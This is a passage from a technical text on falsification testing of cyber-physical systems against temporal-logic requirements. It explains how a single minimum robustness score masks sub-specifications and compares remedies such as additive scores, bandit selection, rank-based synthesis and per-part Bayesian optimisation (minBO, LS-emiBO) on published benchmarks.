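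Compositional falsification keeps more of the earlier results usable when a component changes. The region of uncertainty depends on the brakes, the speed and the formula, but not on the real classifier, because Dreossi and colleagues compute it with idealised classifiers. After retraining the classifier, a tester can keep the range of 30 to 85 metres and only has to repeat the picture search and the final tests in the full system. If the engineers change the brakes, the range is out of date, but the record of which pictures the network misses still holds for the pictures already tried. The picture search may have to extend to distances that did not matter before.

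The set-up also carries over, including the formula, the input ranges and the sampling step. It still needs a quick review, because a retrained network may react faster than the old one, and the sampling step could then be too coarse to catch a short violation.

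## Why one score for many requirements hides most of them

The requirements for a car with learned perception must cover distance, progress and unnecessary braking, and industrial models can have dozens of requirements. At Volvo, Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues converted 58 requirements for a model of an electric car's motor and 36 for a model of its battery into STL (*Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, 2019). The motor formulas had 61 operators on average, and the largest had 336.

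Testing requirements one at a time multiplies the number of simulations. If a simulation took one minute, 58 searches of 1,500 simulations each would take 60 days, compared with 25 hours for a single search. Scoring a finished run against one more formula takes almost no time. According to Mathesen and colleagues, this difference is why testers join their requirements with "and" and search for a violation of the combined requirement. Any such violation breaks at least one of the original requirements, but the search receives only the lowest of the 58 scores from each run.

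### Masking with and without a difference in units

Mathesen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vehicle whose speed must stay below 20 mph and whose engine speed must stay below 4,000 rpm. Vehicle-speed margins are in the tens and engine-speed margins are in the thousands, so vehicle speed nearly always sets the combined score. The table shows three invented runs. Each normalised margin is the raw margin divided by its limit (20 or 4,000).

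| Run | Peak speed | Peak rpm | Raw margins | Raw score | Normalised margins | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3,990 | 5 and 10 | 5 | 0.25 and 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| B | 15 | 3,500 | 5 and 500 | 5 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.125 |
| C | 17 | 3,500 | 3 and 500 | 3 | 0.15 and 0.125 | 0.125 |

Runs A and B both have a raw score of 5, although run A came within 10 rpm of breaking the engine limit. The score therefore doesn't direct an optimiser to continue from A. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, call this the scale problem. They point out that the choice of unit can make it worse. In revolutions per hour, for example, the engine limit becomes 240,000.

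Normalising fixes the comparison between A and B, because A now has a much lower score. But B and C now have the same score, even though C is closer to breaking the speed limit, because the engine speed now masks the speed instead of the other way round.

Masking can therefore persist even when all the margins are on the same scale, and it does most harm when a violation is confined to a small region. Suppose the only input is a constant throttle between 0 and 100, and the normalised speed margin is 0.1 everywhere. The engine-speed margin is 0.6, except between throttles of 70 and 74, where it falls linearly to −0.1 at 72 and rises linearly back to 0.6. An optimiser that receives the engine-speed margin can detect this dip at any throttle between 70 and 74. The combined score stays at 0.1 except between about 71.4 and 72.6, where the engine-speed margin is lower than that, so it reveals only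 29% of the dip's width. With three inputs and a dip of the same shape in every direction, it would reveal about 2% of the dip's volume.

### Requirements that are conjunctive without looking it

Many requirements that look like a single requirement are conjunctive specifications. "Always (A and B)" means the same as "always A and always B", and it has the same robustness, because the minimum over time of the smaller margin equals the smaller of the two margins' minimums over time. The steam condenser's requirement that the pressure stay between 87 and 87.5 therefore has two sub-specifications, one for each limit. "If A then (B and C)" splits in the same way into "if A then B" and "if A then C".

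"Eventually (A and B)" cannot be split into "eventually A" and "eventually B", because A and B must hold at the same moment. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) find which part caused a failure in such a formula by replacing one part with "true" and evaluating the same run again, a method they describe in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. If the formula now holds, the replaced part was a cause. Sometimes replacing either part makes the formula hold, for instance when A and B both occur but never at the same time.

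Masking occurs even within a single requirement "always A", because "always" is an "and" over time. If a 10-second run is sampled every 0.01 seconds, the score reflects only the worst sample and masks the other 1,000.

### Three kinds of sub-specification coverage

A claim that a campaign "covered" all the requirements can mean that they were all checked, all pursued or all violated. A sub-specification is *checked* on a run if the monitor evaluates it on that run's output. The search *pursues* a sub-specification if it chooses inputs to lower that sub-specification's own score. A sub-specification is *violated* if at least one run gives it a negative score.

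If the combined score is positive, the run satisfied every part of the specification. If it is negative, at least one part failed, but the score does not show which one or how the others scored. It makes sense for the monitor to record all n scores for every run, since the simulation has already produced the data and checking it takes little computation.

A search that minimises the combined score tries to lower whichever part currently scores lowest, which may be the same part throughout. In the invented run of the magnet requirement NNx, the overshoot, settling and holding parts scored 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10. The monitor checked all three, but an optimiser would have tried to lower the overshoot score. Counting how often each part set the minimum shows whether one part dominated the search, without extra simulations. If the overshoot part set it in 1,480 of 1,500 runs, the search hardly tried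 to lower the other two.

Testing can't establish that a campaign has violated every part that can be violated. Some parts may be unbreakable, and a part that no input can violate produces the same record as one whose violations the search missed. Sometimes the cause is a mistake in the formula. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalise the requirement that a car's speed must exceed 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and stay there for 20 seconds. One of them wrote:

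◇[0,30] ( v > 100 → □[0,20] v > 100 )

No run can violate this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the condition is false at that moment and the implication holds. If the speed exceeds 100 for all 30 seconds, the implication holds at the start. A search would use its whole budget without finding a violation.

A search that stops at its first violation also leaves open whether the other parts can be violated. Continuing with the same combined score may not help, because the violated part now has a negative score and the easiest way to lower the total is often to violate that part further. The tester can remove the violated part, but must then run another search.

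Parts can also fail together, and joint failures may have a different cause from separate ones. With n parts, there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 patterns of violation, which is 7 for the magnet's three parts, 1,023 for ten parts and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for the 58 motor requirements. Some patterns are impossible, because a part that follows from the others can never fail alone. For example, one participant in an earlier study wrote a specification that required a speed to stay above 100 for 40 seconds and also to exceed 100 within ten seconds of every moment in that period. Any speed that meets the first requirement also meets the second.

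That study had 30 participants, 20 of them with little or no experience of requirements. Dokhanchi and colleagues ran an automatic check on 87 of the participants' formulas. Five were impossible to satisfy or impossible to violate, nine contained a redundant part, and five had some other part that did not affect the verdict. Such checks need no simulations, so they are worth running before a campaign. They do not find parts that cannot be violated because of how the system behaves.

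### Vacuous satisfaction

A run can also satisfy a sub-specification without testing what the engineers care about. For example, one transmission requirement is "if engine speed stays below 3,000, then vehicle speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds". A run in which engine speed goes above 3,000 satisfies this requirement vacuously, meaning it passes at any vehicle speed.

Mathesen and colleagues combined this requirement with two others that have the same condition. One limits the speed to 50 for 8 seconds, and the other limits it to 65 for 20 seconds. A run in which the engine reaches 3,400 passes all three vacuously. If that happened in 1,400 of 1,500 runs, only 100 runs would have tested any of the speed limits.

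Dokhanchi and colleagues detect vacuous runs by evaluating a second formula that is true when the condition never holds during the period in which it matters. For "whenever a request arrives in the first 5 seconds, an acknowledgement follows within 10", the second formula is "no request arrives in the first 5 seconds". In nested formulas, the intervals add up. If an outer "always" covers seconds 1 to 2 and an inner one covers 4 to 6 seconds after that, a condition inside both matters from second 5 to second 8. They argue that testers should worry about a search that finds no violations if most of its runs were vacuous.

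When the search tests only the transmission requirement, the score steers it away from vacuous runs. A run with an engine peak of 3,400 scores at least 400 and one with a peak of 3,100 scores at least 100, so the score pushes the optimiser towards lower engine speeds. Joining the requirement with others can remove this guidance. If another part has a margin of 40, the combined score is 40 in both cases. Vacuous passes often have large margins, so other parts easily mask them, and the search may never produce a run that meets the condition. A tester should therefore count a conditional sub-specification as checked only on runs where its condition held.

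### Changing the score

One remedy is to replace the minimum with a formula that responds to every part. Eddeland and colleagues use valued Booleans, which pair a verdict of true or false with a robustness that is never negative. For two satisfied parts with margins x and y, their additive "and" gives

1 / (1/x + 1/y)

which is also the formula for two electrical resistors in parallel. If one part is false, the result is false with that part's value, and if both are false, their values add up. The verdict is always the same as in ordinary logic, so the change affects only the search.

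In the table above, runs A and B had the same raw score of 5, but their additive scores are 3.3 and 4.95. With normalised margins, B and C now differ too, scoring 0.083 and 0.068. The smaller margin still has the most influence, so units still matter. In run B, for example, lowering the peak engine speed from 3,500 to 3,000 would raise the raw additive score only from 4.95 to 4.98.

Adding up margins can also misdirect the search. The additive "always" combines all the moments of a run, so a long stretch of large margins can outweigh a near miss. For example, one 50-second run has a margin of 3 for 49 seconds and 1 for one second, while another has a margin of 6 for 49 seconds and 0.2 for one second. The second run came much closer to a violation, and the minimum ranks it that way, but its additive score is higher, at 0.076 compared with 0.058 for the first.

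The experiments had mixed results. For each setting, Eddeland and colleagues used simulated annealing to run 20 searches of up to 1,000 simulations each. They also included a pass-or-fail score, which gives the search no guidance. The table shows how many searches succeeded for some of their requirements.

| Requirement | Minimum | Additive | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed reaches 2,000 within 40 s | 14 | 20 | 0 |
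| Transmission avoids a particular gear sequence | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| In fourth gear with the throttle between 45 and 50, engine speed stays below 3,500 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Each of four gears, once engaged, stays engaged for 1 s | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Air-fuel error stays below 17% | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Artificial system whose score leads away from the violation | 3 | 3 | 20 |

Surrogate models did badly on the gear sequence requirement because the score had only two values. The additive score instead adds up the mismatches across the five time windows, so it falls as more of the sequence matches, which guides the search. This benefit comes from a requirement where the search must achieve several things at once, whereas breaking one part is enough to falsify a conjunctive specification.

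The additive score did much worse than the minimum on the requirement about staying in gear, which is a conjunction of four parts. Another conjunction limits the delta-sigma modulator's three internal states. One of them is by far the easiest to push out of range, and Eddeland and colleagues conclude that information about the other two only dilutes the score. In their published counts for this system, the additive and pass-or-fail searches succeed less often as the input range widens, the opposite of what Abbas and colleagues found. Those two rows are probably in reverse order. If so, the minimum and the additive score each succeeded in 12 of 20 searches on the narrowest range, which fits the explanation.

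Eddeland and colleagues conclude that the best score depends on both the system and the requirement, and that choosing one for a black box is very difficult. An additive score is worth trying when the ordinary one is flat, but it does not always prevent masking. Comparing both with the pass-or-fail score will show whether either helps.

### Treating the parts in turn

Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the scores. For requirements of the form "always (A and B)", their method treats the choice between A and B as a multi-armed bandit problem. In the standard version, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and must divide plays between trying each machine and using the one that has paid best. Here, playing a machine means spending a round of the search on one sub-formula.

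In each round, the method

1. chooses A or B according to their rewards so far and how often it has tried each;
2. gives the optimiser, CMA-ES, only the earlier inputs and scores from rounds spent on that sub-formula;
3. simulates the inputs that the optimiser proposes and scores them against that sub-formula alone.

The reward is the fraction by which the search has lowered the sub-formula's score so far, called the hill-climbing gain:

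gain = (highest score − latest score) / highest score

If the speed margin has fallen from 40 to 10, its gain is 0.75. If the engine-speed margin has fallen from 800 to 600, its gain is 0.25, whether the margin is measured in revolutions per minute or per hour. Multiplying a margin by a constant therefore doesn't affect the choice.

One of the two selection rules, ε-greedy, usually picks the part with the higher gain and occasionally picks at random. The other, UCB1, picks the part with the highest value of

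gain + c √(2 ln N / Nᵢ)

where N is the number of rounds so far, Nᵢ is the number spent on part i and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has spent seven rounds on speed and three on engine speed, with the gains above. Speed has a value of 0.75 + 0.81 = 1.56 and engine speed has 0.25 + 1.24 = 1.49, so speed gets the next round. If two more rounds on speed bring no progress, the values become 1.49 and 1.54, and the search switches to engine speed.

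The only conjunctive requirement in the experiments was that a car's speed stay below a limit and its engine speed stay below 4,780. Zhang and colleagues compared the bandits with Breach, which also used CMA-ES but took the minimum of the two margins. They then multiplied the speed signal and its limit by various factors, which leaves the problem unchanged apart from the units. The table gives the average number of successes in 30 searches, for speed limits from 133 to 137.

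| Speed multiplied by | Breach | ε-greedy | UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 27.8 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.4 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.6 | 28.0 |

Multiplying the speed signal by 10 puts the two signals on comparable scales, as normalising would, but Breach then almost stopped finding violations. Zhang and colleagues observed that the search was targeting the engine limit, which no input can break. Multiplying by 0.01 makes the scale mismatch much worse, yet Breach then found a violation nearly every time, probably because the tiny speed margin always set the score and the speed limit is the part that can fail. Normalising therefore only changes which part of the specification the search targets. It helps if that part can fail, which the tester doesn't know beforehand.

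The bandits succeeded in over 90% of searches at every scale because they switch to another part when one stops improving. This is strong evidence that they overcome the scale problem, but for conjunctions the evidence comes from a single formula tested with different limits. The other ten formulas in the study have the form "always (A or B)", which includes conditional requirements. For these, the method scores A only at moments when B is false, and vice versa, because a violation needs both to be false at the same moment. UCB1 found more violations than Breach on average for all ten formulas, but not in every version of them. In one version, Breach succeeded in all 30 searches and UCB1 in 23.

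The method also handles only two sub-formulas; with more, it would have to divide the available simulations among many requirements. Each round takes roughly 30 simulations, because the optimiser moves about ten candidate inputs three times each, and that is a lot if each simulation takes an hour. The published algorithm scores a run only against the chosen part, so a run aimed at the speed limit could break the engine limit unnoticed. Checking both parts on every run would fix this with almost no extra computation, but the optimiser for each part would still not use results from rounds spent on the other. Methods such as minBO and conBO use every run to model every part.

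### Satisfying all the parts at once

Masking also affects the opposite problem, conjunctive synthesis, where the goal is an input that satisfies every part. Sato, Waga and Hasuo (2020), in *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis*, give the example of breaking in a new car. The engine must stay at or below 2,400 rpm and the speed at or below 60, but the car must reach third gear. The search now tries to raise the lowest margin above zero. They compare three inputs:

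| Input | Engine margin | Speed margin | Gear margin | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 |
| 3 | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 |

Input 1 scores better under the minimum. It applies full brake and no throttle, so the car barely moves. Input 2 is almost a solution because it exceeds the engine limit by only 9 rpm.

Sato and colleagues treat one part as the objective and the others as constraints, and compare inputs by rank. Each input gets a rank for its objective score, one for how badly it violates each constraint, and one for the number of constraints it violates. The input whose ranks have the lowest total is best. With the engine limit as the objective, the totals are 7, 5 and 8, so input 2 comes first. Ranks don't depend on units, so a margin in the thousands has no more weight than one of 1 or 2.

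Sato and colleagues ran 20 searches of up to ten minutes for each problem. With the engine limit at 2,400, ranking succeeded in 19 searches, compared with 7 for the same CMA-ES program using the minimum. At 2,300, ranking succeeded in 9 and the minimum in none. But these results depend on choosing the engine limit as the objective. With the gear as the objective, ranking succeeded in only 6 searches at 2,400 and none at 2,300. They suggest choosing the part that seems hardest to satisfy, which requires some knowledge of the system.

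Ranking suits cases where a violation needs several conditions at once. To break "if engine speed stays below 3,000, then vehicle speed stays below 35", the search has to keep the engine below 3,000 and still get the car to 35, which is a synthesis problem with two parts. Another such case is looking for a run that breaks two particular sub-specifications together. Ranking does not directly help to falsify a conjunctive specification, where one broken part is enough and the difficulty is finding which part can break.

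## Modelling each sub-specification separately

Every simulation provides evidence about every part of a conjunctive specification, but a search that receives only the lowest score loses most of that evidence. Minimum Bayesian optimisation, or minBO, keeps it by fitting a separate surrogate model to each sub-specification. Mathesen and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 and built it into S-TaLiRo as an optimiser. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), which uses a search based on neural networks, also argues that the separate scores contain more information than their minimum.

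### How minBO chooses a simulation

For a specification with n parts, minBO works as follows:

1. Choose a set of starting inputs with a Latin hypercube design. For 20 starting points, this design cuts each input's range into 20 equal slices and puts exactly one point in each slice. Simulate every starting point and record all n scores.
2. Fit n Gaussian processes, one per sub-specification. They all use the same inputs, but each has its own set of scores.
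3. Find y\*, the lowest score that any part has had so far.
4. For each part, find the input with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which that part's score would fall below y\*.
5. Of these n candidate inputs, simulate the one with the highest expected improvement. Add its n scores to the data and return to step 2.

Each round takes one simulation, however many parts the specification has.

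The shared value y\* keeps the search focused on violating the conjunction. If the lowest score so far is a vehicle-speed margin of 5, lowering the engine-speed margin from 900 to 800 would bring the engine limit closer to violation but would not lower the combined score. In minBO, an input is promising for the engine limit only if it might bring the engine-speed margin below 5.

The invented throttle example from the discussion of masking shows how this helps. The speed margin was 0.1 everywhere, and the engine-speed margin was 0.6 except for a narrow dip between throttles of 70 and 74. A run at a throttle of 71 has an engine-speed margin of 0.25, but its combined score is 0.1, the same as at most other throttles, so it doesn't direct ordinary Bayesian optimisation back to that area. In minBO, the engine-speed model has one score of 0.25 among scores of 0.6, so it predicts lower values near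 71, and the next simulation will probably be there. A run still has to land in the dip first, but it can land anywhere in the dip, not only in the 29% of it where the engine-speed margin is below 0.1 and lowers the combined score.

Mathesen and colleagues give an example with three functions of one input between 0 and 1. The goal is to find the lowest value that any of them reaches, which the third function reaches at 0.72. After the same four samples, ordinary Bayesian optimisation would next try 0.40, whereas minBO would try 0.67. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation models the combined score, which mixes values from different functions, so its model doesn't clearly show the third function's descent. The example covers a single step from one set of samples, so it doesn't measure how often minBO helps.

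Modelling each part separately requires more computation between simulations. After m simulations, Mathesen and colleagues estimate that ordinary Bayesian optimisation takes O(m²) time, plus O(m³) for a preparatory matrix inversion. Their estimate for minBO is O(nm²), which grows linearly with the number of parts, n. They consider the increase negligible because a simulation normally takes much longer, but that depends on the system being simulated. If fitting and searching one surrogate takes two seconds, the 58 motor requirements at Volvo would need about two minutes per round. That adds little to an hour-long simulation, but it would be most of the running time if a simulation took one second.

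### Units still influence the choice

Separate models prevent a part with small margins from hiding the others, but step 5 compares expected improvements in their raw units, so a part with large numbers can dominate the choice of the next simulation.

Suppose a jet has one requirement on its altitude and another on its roll angle, and the lowest score so far is a roll margin of 0.005. At one candidate input, the altitude model predicts a margin of 500 with a standard deviation of 300. At another, the roll model predicts a margin of 0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The table shows the expected improvement for each candidate and the modelled probability that it violates the requirement in question.

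| Part | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 500 | 300 | 5.9 | 4.8% |
| Roll | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 16% |

minBO would simulate the altitude candidate, because its expected improvement is about 3,000 times larger, even though the roll candidate is over three times as likely to break its requirement. Under the minimum, the part with the smallest numbers sets the score. Under minBO, the part with the largest numbers tends to attract the simulations, at least until its model becomes confident that no violation is near.

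This is still an improvement on masking, because the altitude model's uncertainty shrinks as the search collects data, and the search then moves on to the other parts. A tester can reduce the effect by dividing each margin by its typical size before fitting the models. Unlike normalising before taking a minimum, this doesn't hide any part's scores. A tester could also choose the candidate with the highest probability of violation, because probabilities have no units, although the published method does not do this.

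### Tests against ordinary Bayesian optimisation

Mathesen and colleagues first tested minBO on artificial problems made of three functions, with every input between −15 and 15. One function has a minimum of 0 and the other two have a minimum of 5, so a search can settle in a low point of the wrong function. They repeated each search 50 times and gave both methods the same starting points, so differences in the results come from how the methods chose later points.

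| Inputs | Samples | Method | Average gap to the lowest value | Average distance from its location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | minBO | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 50 | Ordinary Bayesian | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 80 | minBO | 3.7 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 80 | Ordinary Bayesian | 6.7 | 23.8 |

The gaps for ordinary Bayesian optimisation are about as large as they would be if most of its searches ended near the minima of the wrong functions. With two inputs, minBO usually came close to the right minimum. With three inputs, it did better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation, but its average distance of 13.3 means that many of its searches also ended far from the target.

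They then ran both methods on two simulated systems, each with a three-part specification. They allowed 300 simulations per search and again repeated each search 50 times. The means and medians below include only successful searches.

| System | Method | Successful searches | Mean simulations | Median simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 collision avoidance | minBO | 50 of 50 | 16.3 | 16 |
| F-16 collision avoidance | Ordinary Bayesian | 38 of 50 | 24.5 | 21.5 |
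| Automatic transmission | minBO | 48 of 50 | 68.7 | 61 |
| Automatic transmission | Ordinary Bayesian | 49 of 50 | 65.8 | 57 |

On the F-16, an autopilot takes over to keep the jet from hitting the ground. The first part of the specification requires the altitude to stay above zero for 15 seconds. The second requires the jet's roll and pitch to be within narrow bands when the autopilot switches off, and the third requires the autopilot to switch off at some point.

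Mathesen and colleagues attribute minBO's advantage to the difference in scale between these parts. The permitted roll lies between 0.02 and 0.04, so in any run where the autopilot switches off, the margin of the second part is at most 0.01. When the jet is well clear of the ground, its altitude margin is many thousands of times larger. The combined score therefore gives almost no information about altitude until the jet is about to crash.

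The pattern of failures fits this explanation. When ordinary Bayesian optimisation succeeded, it needed 24.5 simulations on average, but 12 searches found no violation in 300 simulations. If violations had merely been rare, the successes would have been spread across all 300. Instead, some searches seem to have settled on the wrong part and stayed there.

minBO's count barely varied. The 95% confidence interval for its mean is only 0.12 wide on either side, so nearly every search must have taken 16 or 17 simulations. If the F-16 searches began with 15 starting points, as the artificial problem with three inputs did, minBO found a violation with the first or second input that it chose itself.

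However, Mathesen and colleagues do not report which part of the specification the searches violated. In the tests by Ramezani and colleagues, plain Bayesian optimisation found a crash of the F-16 in only 25% of searches with up to 1,000 simulations. If the two set-ups were similar, a violation after 16 simulations may have concerned roll and pitch instead of altitude. In that case, the masking of altitude could not fully explain minBO's success. Mathesen and colleagues could have settled this by counting the violations of each part, using scores the monitor had already computed.

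The three parts of the transmission specification are speed limits of 35, 50 and 65, each of which applies only if engine speed stays below 3,000. Mathesen and colleagues attribute the equal results to the similarity of the parts, whose scores are on the same scale.

The shared condition makes the parts even more alike. If the engine peaks at 3,400, all three parts score 400, because none of the speed margins can exceed 65. The three models receive the same score on every such run. The scores for the three limits differ only on runs that meet the condition or narrowly miss it. A tester can check how similar the parts are by comparing the n scores from the starting points. If they rise and fall together, separate models will bring little benefit.

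The results on these two systems suggest that minBO is a safe replacement for ordinary Bayesian optimisation when simulations are slow. It helped considerably where the parts differed. On the transmission, the ordinary method did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Both specifications have only three parts, so the tests don't show how minBO performs with dozens of parts.

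### Modelling pairs or a selection of parts

minBO models each part as if it were unrelated to the others. Requirements on one system are often related, though. A car that breaks the limit of 35 within 4 seconds is also more likely to break the limit of 50 within 8 seconds.

Chotaliya, Khandait and Pedrielli describe two successors to minBO in a 2026 journal paper. conBO-PS models pairs of sub-specifications to capture the dependence between them, and conBO-LS models only a chosen subset.

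Dependence between parts changes the chance that at least one will fall below the best score. Suppose two parts each have a 10% chance of doing so at some input. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If they always fall together, it is 10%. A method that assumes independence would therefore overrate inputs where several closely related parts look promising. Modelling the dependence is difficult because n parts have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three parts and 1,653 for 58.

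Selecting a subset keeps the number of models small. Khandait (2022), in *Inside the Box*, describes a method of this kind called LS-emiBO, short for large-scale extended minimum Bayesian optimisation. After simulating the starting inputs, it repeats these steps:

1. Label every past input with the part that had the lowest score there, and train a classifier to predict this label for untried inputs.
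2. Use the classifier to estimate the share of the input space in which each part would have the lowest score.
3. Select k parts on the basis of these shares, and fit a Gaussian process to each.
4. For every candidate input x, compute the expected improvement of each selected part and take a weighted average.
5. Simulate the input with the highest average and add the result to the data.

The average in step 4 is

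emi-EI(x) = w₁(x) EI₁(x) + ... + wₖ(x) EIₖ(x)

The weight wᵢ(x) is the probability that part i falls below y\* at x, divided by the sum of these probabilities over the k selected parts. The weights therefore add up to 1.

In an invented example, k = 2 and y\* = 1. At some input, the first part has a predicted score of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second has a predicted score of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.8.

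| Part | Probability of falling below 1 | Weight | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34.5% | 0.77 | 0.115 |
| Second | 10.6% | 0.23 | 0.040 |

The weighted average is 0.77 × 0.115 + 0.23 × 0.040 = 0.098. minBO would give the same input a score of 0.115, the higher of the two expected improvements. So LS-emiBO slightly favours inputs where all the selected parts look promising over inputs where only one does.

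Khandait presents LS-emiBO as a way to model the dependence between parts, which minBO ignores. LS-emiBO models this dependence only indirectly, because it keeps the k Gaussian processes separate and links the parts only through the classifier and the weights. It does not estimate, for example, how likely two speed limits are to fail together.

For 58 requirements and k = 2, LS-emiBO fits two Gaussian processes and a classifier in each round, instead of the 58 Gaussian processes that minBO fits.

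LS-emiBO is very probably an earlier version of conBO-LS. Both come from the same group at Arizona State University, run through PSY-TaLiRo, pick a subset of promising parts and reduce to ordinary Bayesian optimisation when there is only one requirement. The main visible difference is that LS-emiBO stops at the first violation, while the version of conBO-LS that Khandait and colleagues describe in the 2025 competition report removes the violated requirement and continues with the rest. That report mentions a sampler that selects the subset, but no classifier, so the selection rule may also have changed.

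### A part that never has the lowest score

Khandait illustrates the selection with three functions of two inputs, x₁ and x₂:

h₁ = 2 + sin(0.5x₁) + sin(0.5x₂)

h₂ = 4 + sin(0.5x₁ − 1.5) + sin(0.5x₂ − 1.5)

h₃ = 2 + 0.5 sin(0.5x₁ − 3) + 0.5 sin(0.5x₂ − 3)

Each function stands for the robustness of one sub-specification. The second function is never the lowest of the three. Suppose both inputs range from 0 to 7. For each function, the table shows all three scores at the pair of inputs where that function reaches its minimum.

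| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Function at its own lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | 1.30 | 5.82 | 2.48 | h₁ |
| (0, 0) | 2.00 | 2.01 | 1.86 | h₂ |
| (2.86, 2.86) | 3.98 | 3.86 | 1.00 | h₃ |

In the thesis, the search started with 20 samples, added 130 more and selected two functions each time. As the data grew, the classifier's map of which function is lowest changed, and the samples became concentrated where the combined score is low. An accurate classifier gives the second function a share of zero, so the search selects the first and the third. A search for the lowest combined score can ignore the second function because the minimum never comes from it.

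But a part that never has the lowest score can still be violated. Suppose the engineers tighten all three requirements so that every score drops by 2.5. At (0, 0), the scores become −0.50, −0.49 and −0.64, so the run violates all three parts. At (2.86, 2.86), only the third part fails, with a score of −1.50. At (7, 7), the first part fails with −1.20 and the third barely fails, at −0.02. A search that models the first and third parts would concentrate near the last two points, where the second part passes by a wide margin. It could easily finish without finding a run that violates the second part.

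The second part never fails alone, because another part always has a lower score. Its violations are still real and may have a different cause. If the engineers repaired only the faults that make the first and third parts fail, the second could still fail near (0, 0). The campaign would have checked the second part but not pursued it, in the terms used for coverage.

Checking it requires the monitor to keep scoring the parts that the search does not model. The pseudocode in the thesis is unclear on this point. It scores only the k selected parts after each new simulation, but training the classifier requires the scores of all n. A tester who implements the method should compute all n scores on every run, because an unselected part may fail by accident.

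The classifier also creates two risks that minBO doesn't have. First, it learns only from inputs already simulated, so it can't distinguish a part whose score is lowest only in a small, unexplored region from one that is never lowest. Second, its labels depend on raw margins. On the F-16, the altitude margin would hardly ever be the lowest score before a near-crash, so the classifier would give altitude a share close to zero and the search would probably not model it. The scale problem that separate models are meant to solve could therefore return when the classifier selects which parts to model. Putting the margins on comparable scales first would reduce this risk.

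How much an error matters depends on how the method uses the shares. Khandait describes the selection in some places as drawing k parts at random according to their shares, and in others as taking the k parts with the largest shares. Under random selection, a part with a share of 2% occasionally gets a model, but it may never get one if the method always takes the largest shares. Random selection is therefore better for a tester who wants every requirement pursued, preferably with a minimum probability for each part.

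### Results on three conjunctive benchmarks

Three of the competition's benchmarks are explicitly conjunctive. AT6abc joins the three transmission speed limits that Mathesen and colleagues used. NNx is the magnet requirement with an overshoot, a settling and a holding part. CCx requires each of the four gaps between neighbouring cars in the column of five to stay above 7.5 for the first 50 seconds.

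The table combines the thesis's results for random sampling and LS-emiBO with the 2025 competition's results for conBO-LS. Each entry gives the number of successful searches out of ten, with the median number of simulations in brackets. The thesis allowed about 2,000 simulations per search and counted a failed search as 2,000 simulations. LS-emiBO used 20 starting points and selected two parts at a time, while conBO-LS used 100 starting points.

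| Requirement | Input rule | Random sampling (thesis) | LS-emiBO (thesis) | conBO-LS (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT6abc | Free | 10 (33.5) | 10 (29.5) | 10 (47) |
| AT6abc | Fixed | 10 (125.5) | – | 10 (213) |
| NNx | Free | – | – | 0 |
| NNx | Fixed | 10 (488) | 10 (48) | 10 (135) |
| CCx | Free | 9 (472.5) | 10 (70) | 10 (230) |
| CCx | Fixed | 7 (735) | 10 (74) | 10 (225) |

(The thesis prints the same mean and median for LS-emiBO on AT6abc and CCx under the fixed format, which is almost certainly a copying error. The text of the thesis fits the CCx figure, so the table leaves out the other.)

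On AT6abc, neither method has a convincing advantage over random sampling. Separate models also brought no benefit on the same three limits in the minBO experiments. Under the free rule, conBO-LS typically broke the requirement after 47 simulations, before it had finished its 100 starting points, so most of those successes did not depend on its models.

LS-emiBO needed far fewer simulations than random sampling on NNx and CCx. The median fell from 488 to 48 for the magnet and from 735 to 74 for the cars under the fixed format. Some searches on the cars took much longer than the median, which raised the mean to 240.5, but that is still less than a quarter of the mean for random sampling.

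Much of the difference between LS-emiBO and conBO-LS may come from the number of starting points. After the starting points, the median search on NNx used nearly the same number of simulations in both, 28 in LS-emiBO and 35 in conBO-LS. On CCx under the free rule, it used 50 in LS-emiBO and 130 in conBO-LS, but conBO-LS was also searching for violations of the other requirements on the cars, so it could not use every simulation for CCx.

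Under the free rule, conBO-LS never broke NNx. A likely cause is the smooth input signals that its team used under that rule. FReaK, which searches a learned approximation of the system, broke it in all ten searches under the same rule, after a median of 165 simulations. Modelling each part separately cannot compensate for input signals that make the failure hard or impossible to produce.

These results are weaker evidence for separate models than the large differences suggest, because the thesis does not compare LS-emiBO with ordinary Bayesian optimisation of the combined score. Only the minBO experiments isolate the effect of modelling the parts separately. The thesis compares LS-emiBO with random sampling and with Part-X, which divides the input space into regions to estimate where violations lie. The gain over random sampling could come from Bayesian optimisation in general, and the thesis's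 results for single requirements show how large that general gain can be. For the limit of 120 km/h over 20 seconds, where LS-emiBO is the same as ordinary Bayesian optimisation, it succeeded in all ten searches after a median of about 105 simulations, while random sampling failed in all ten. Part-X had a median of 40 simulations on NNx under the fixed format, slightly below LS-emiBO's 48, although its mean was about four times as high.

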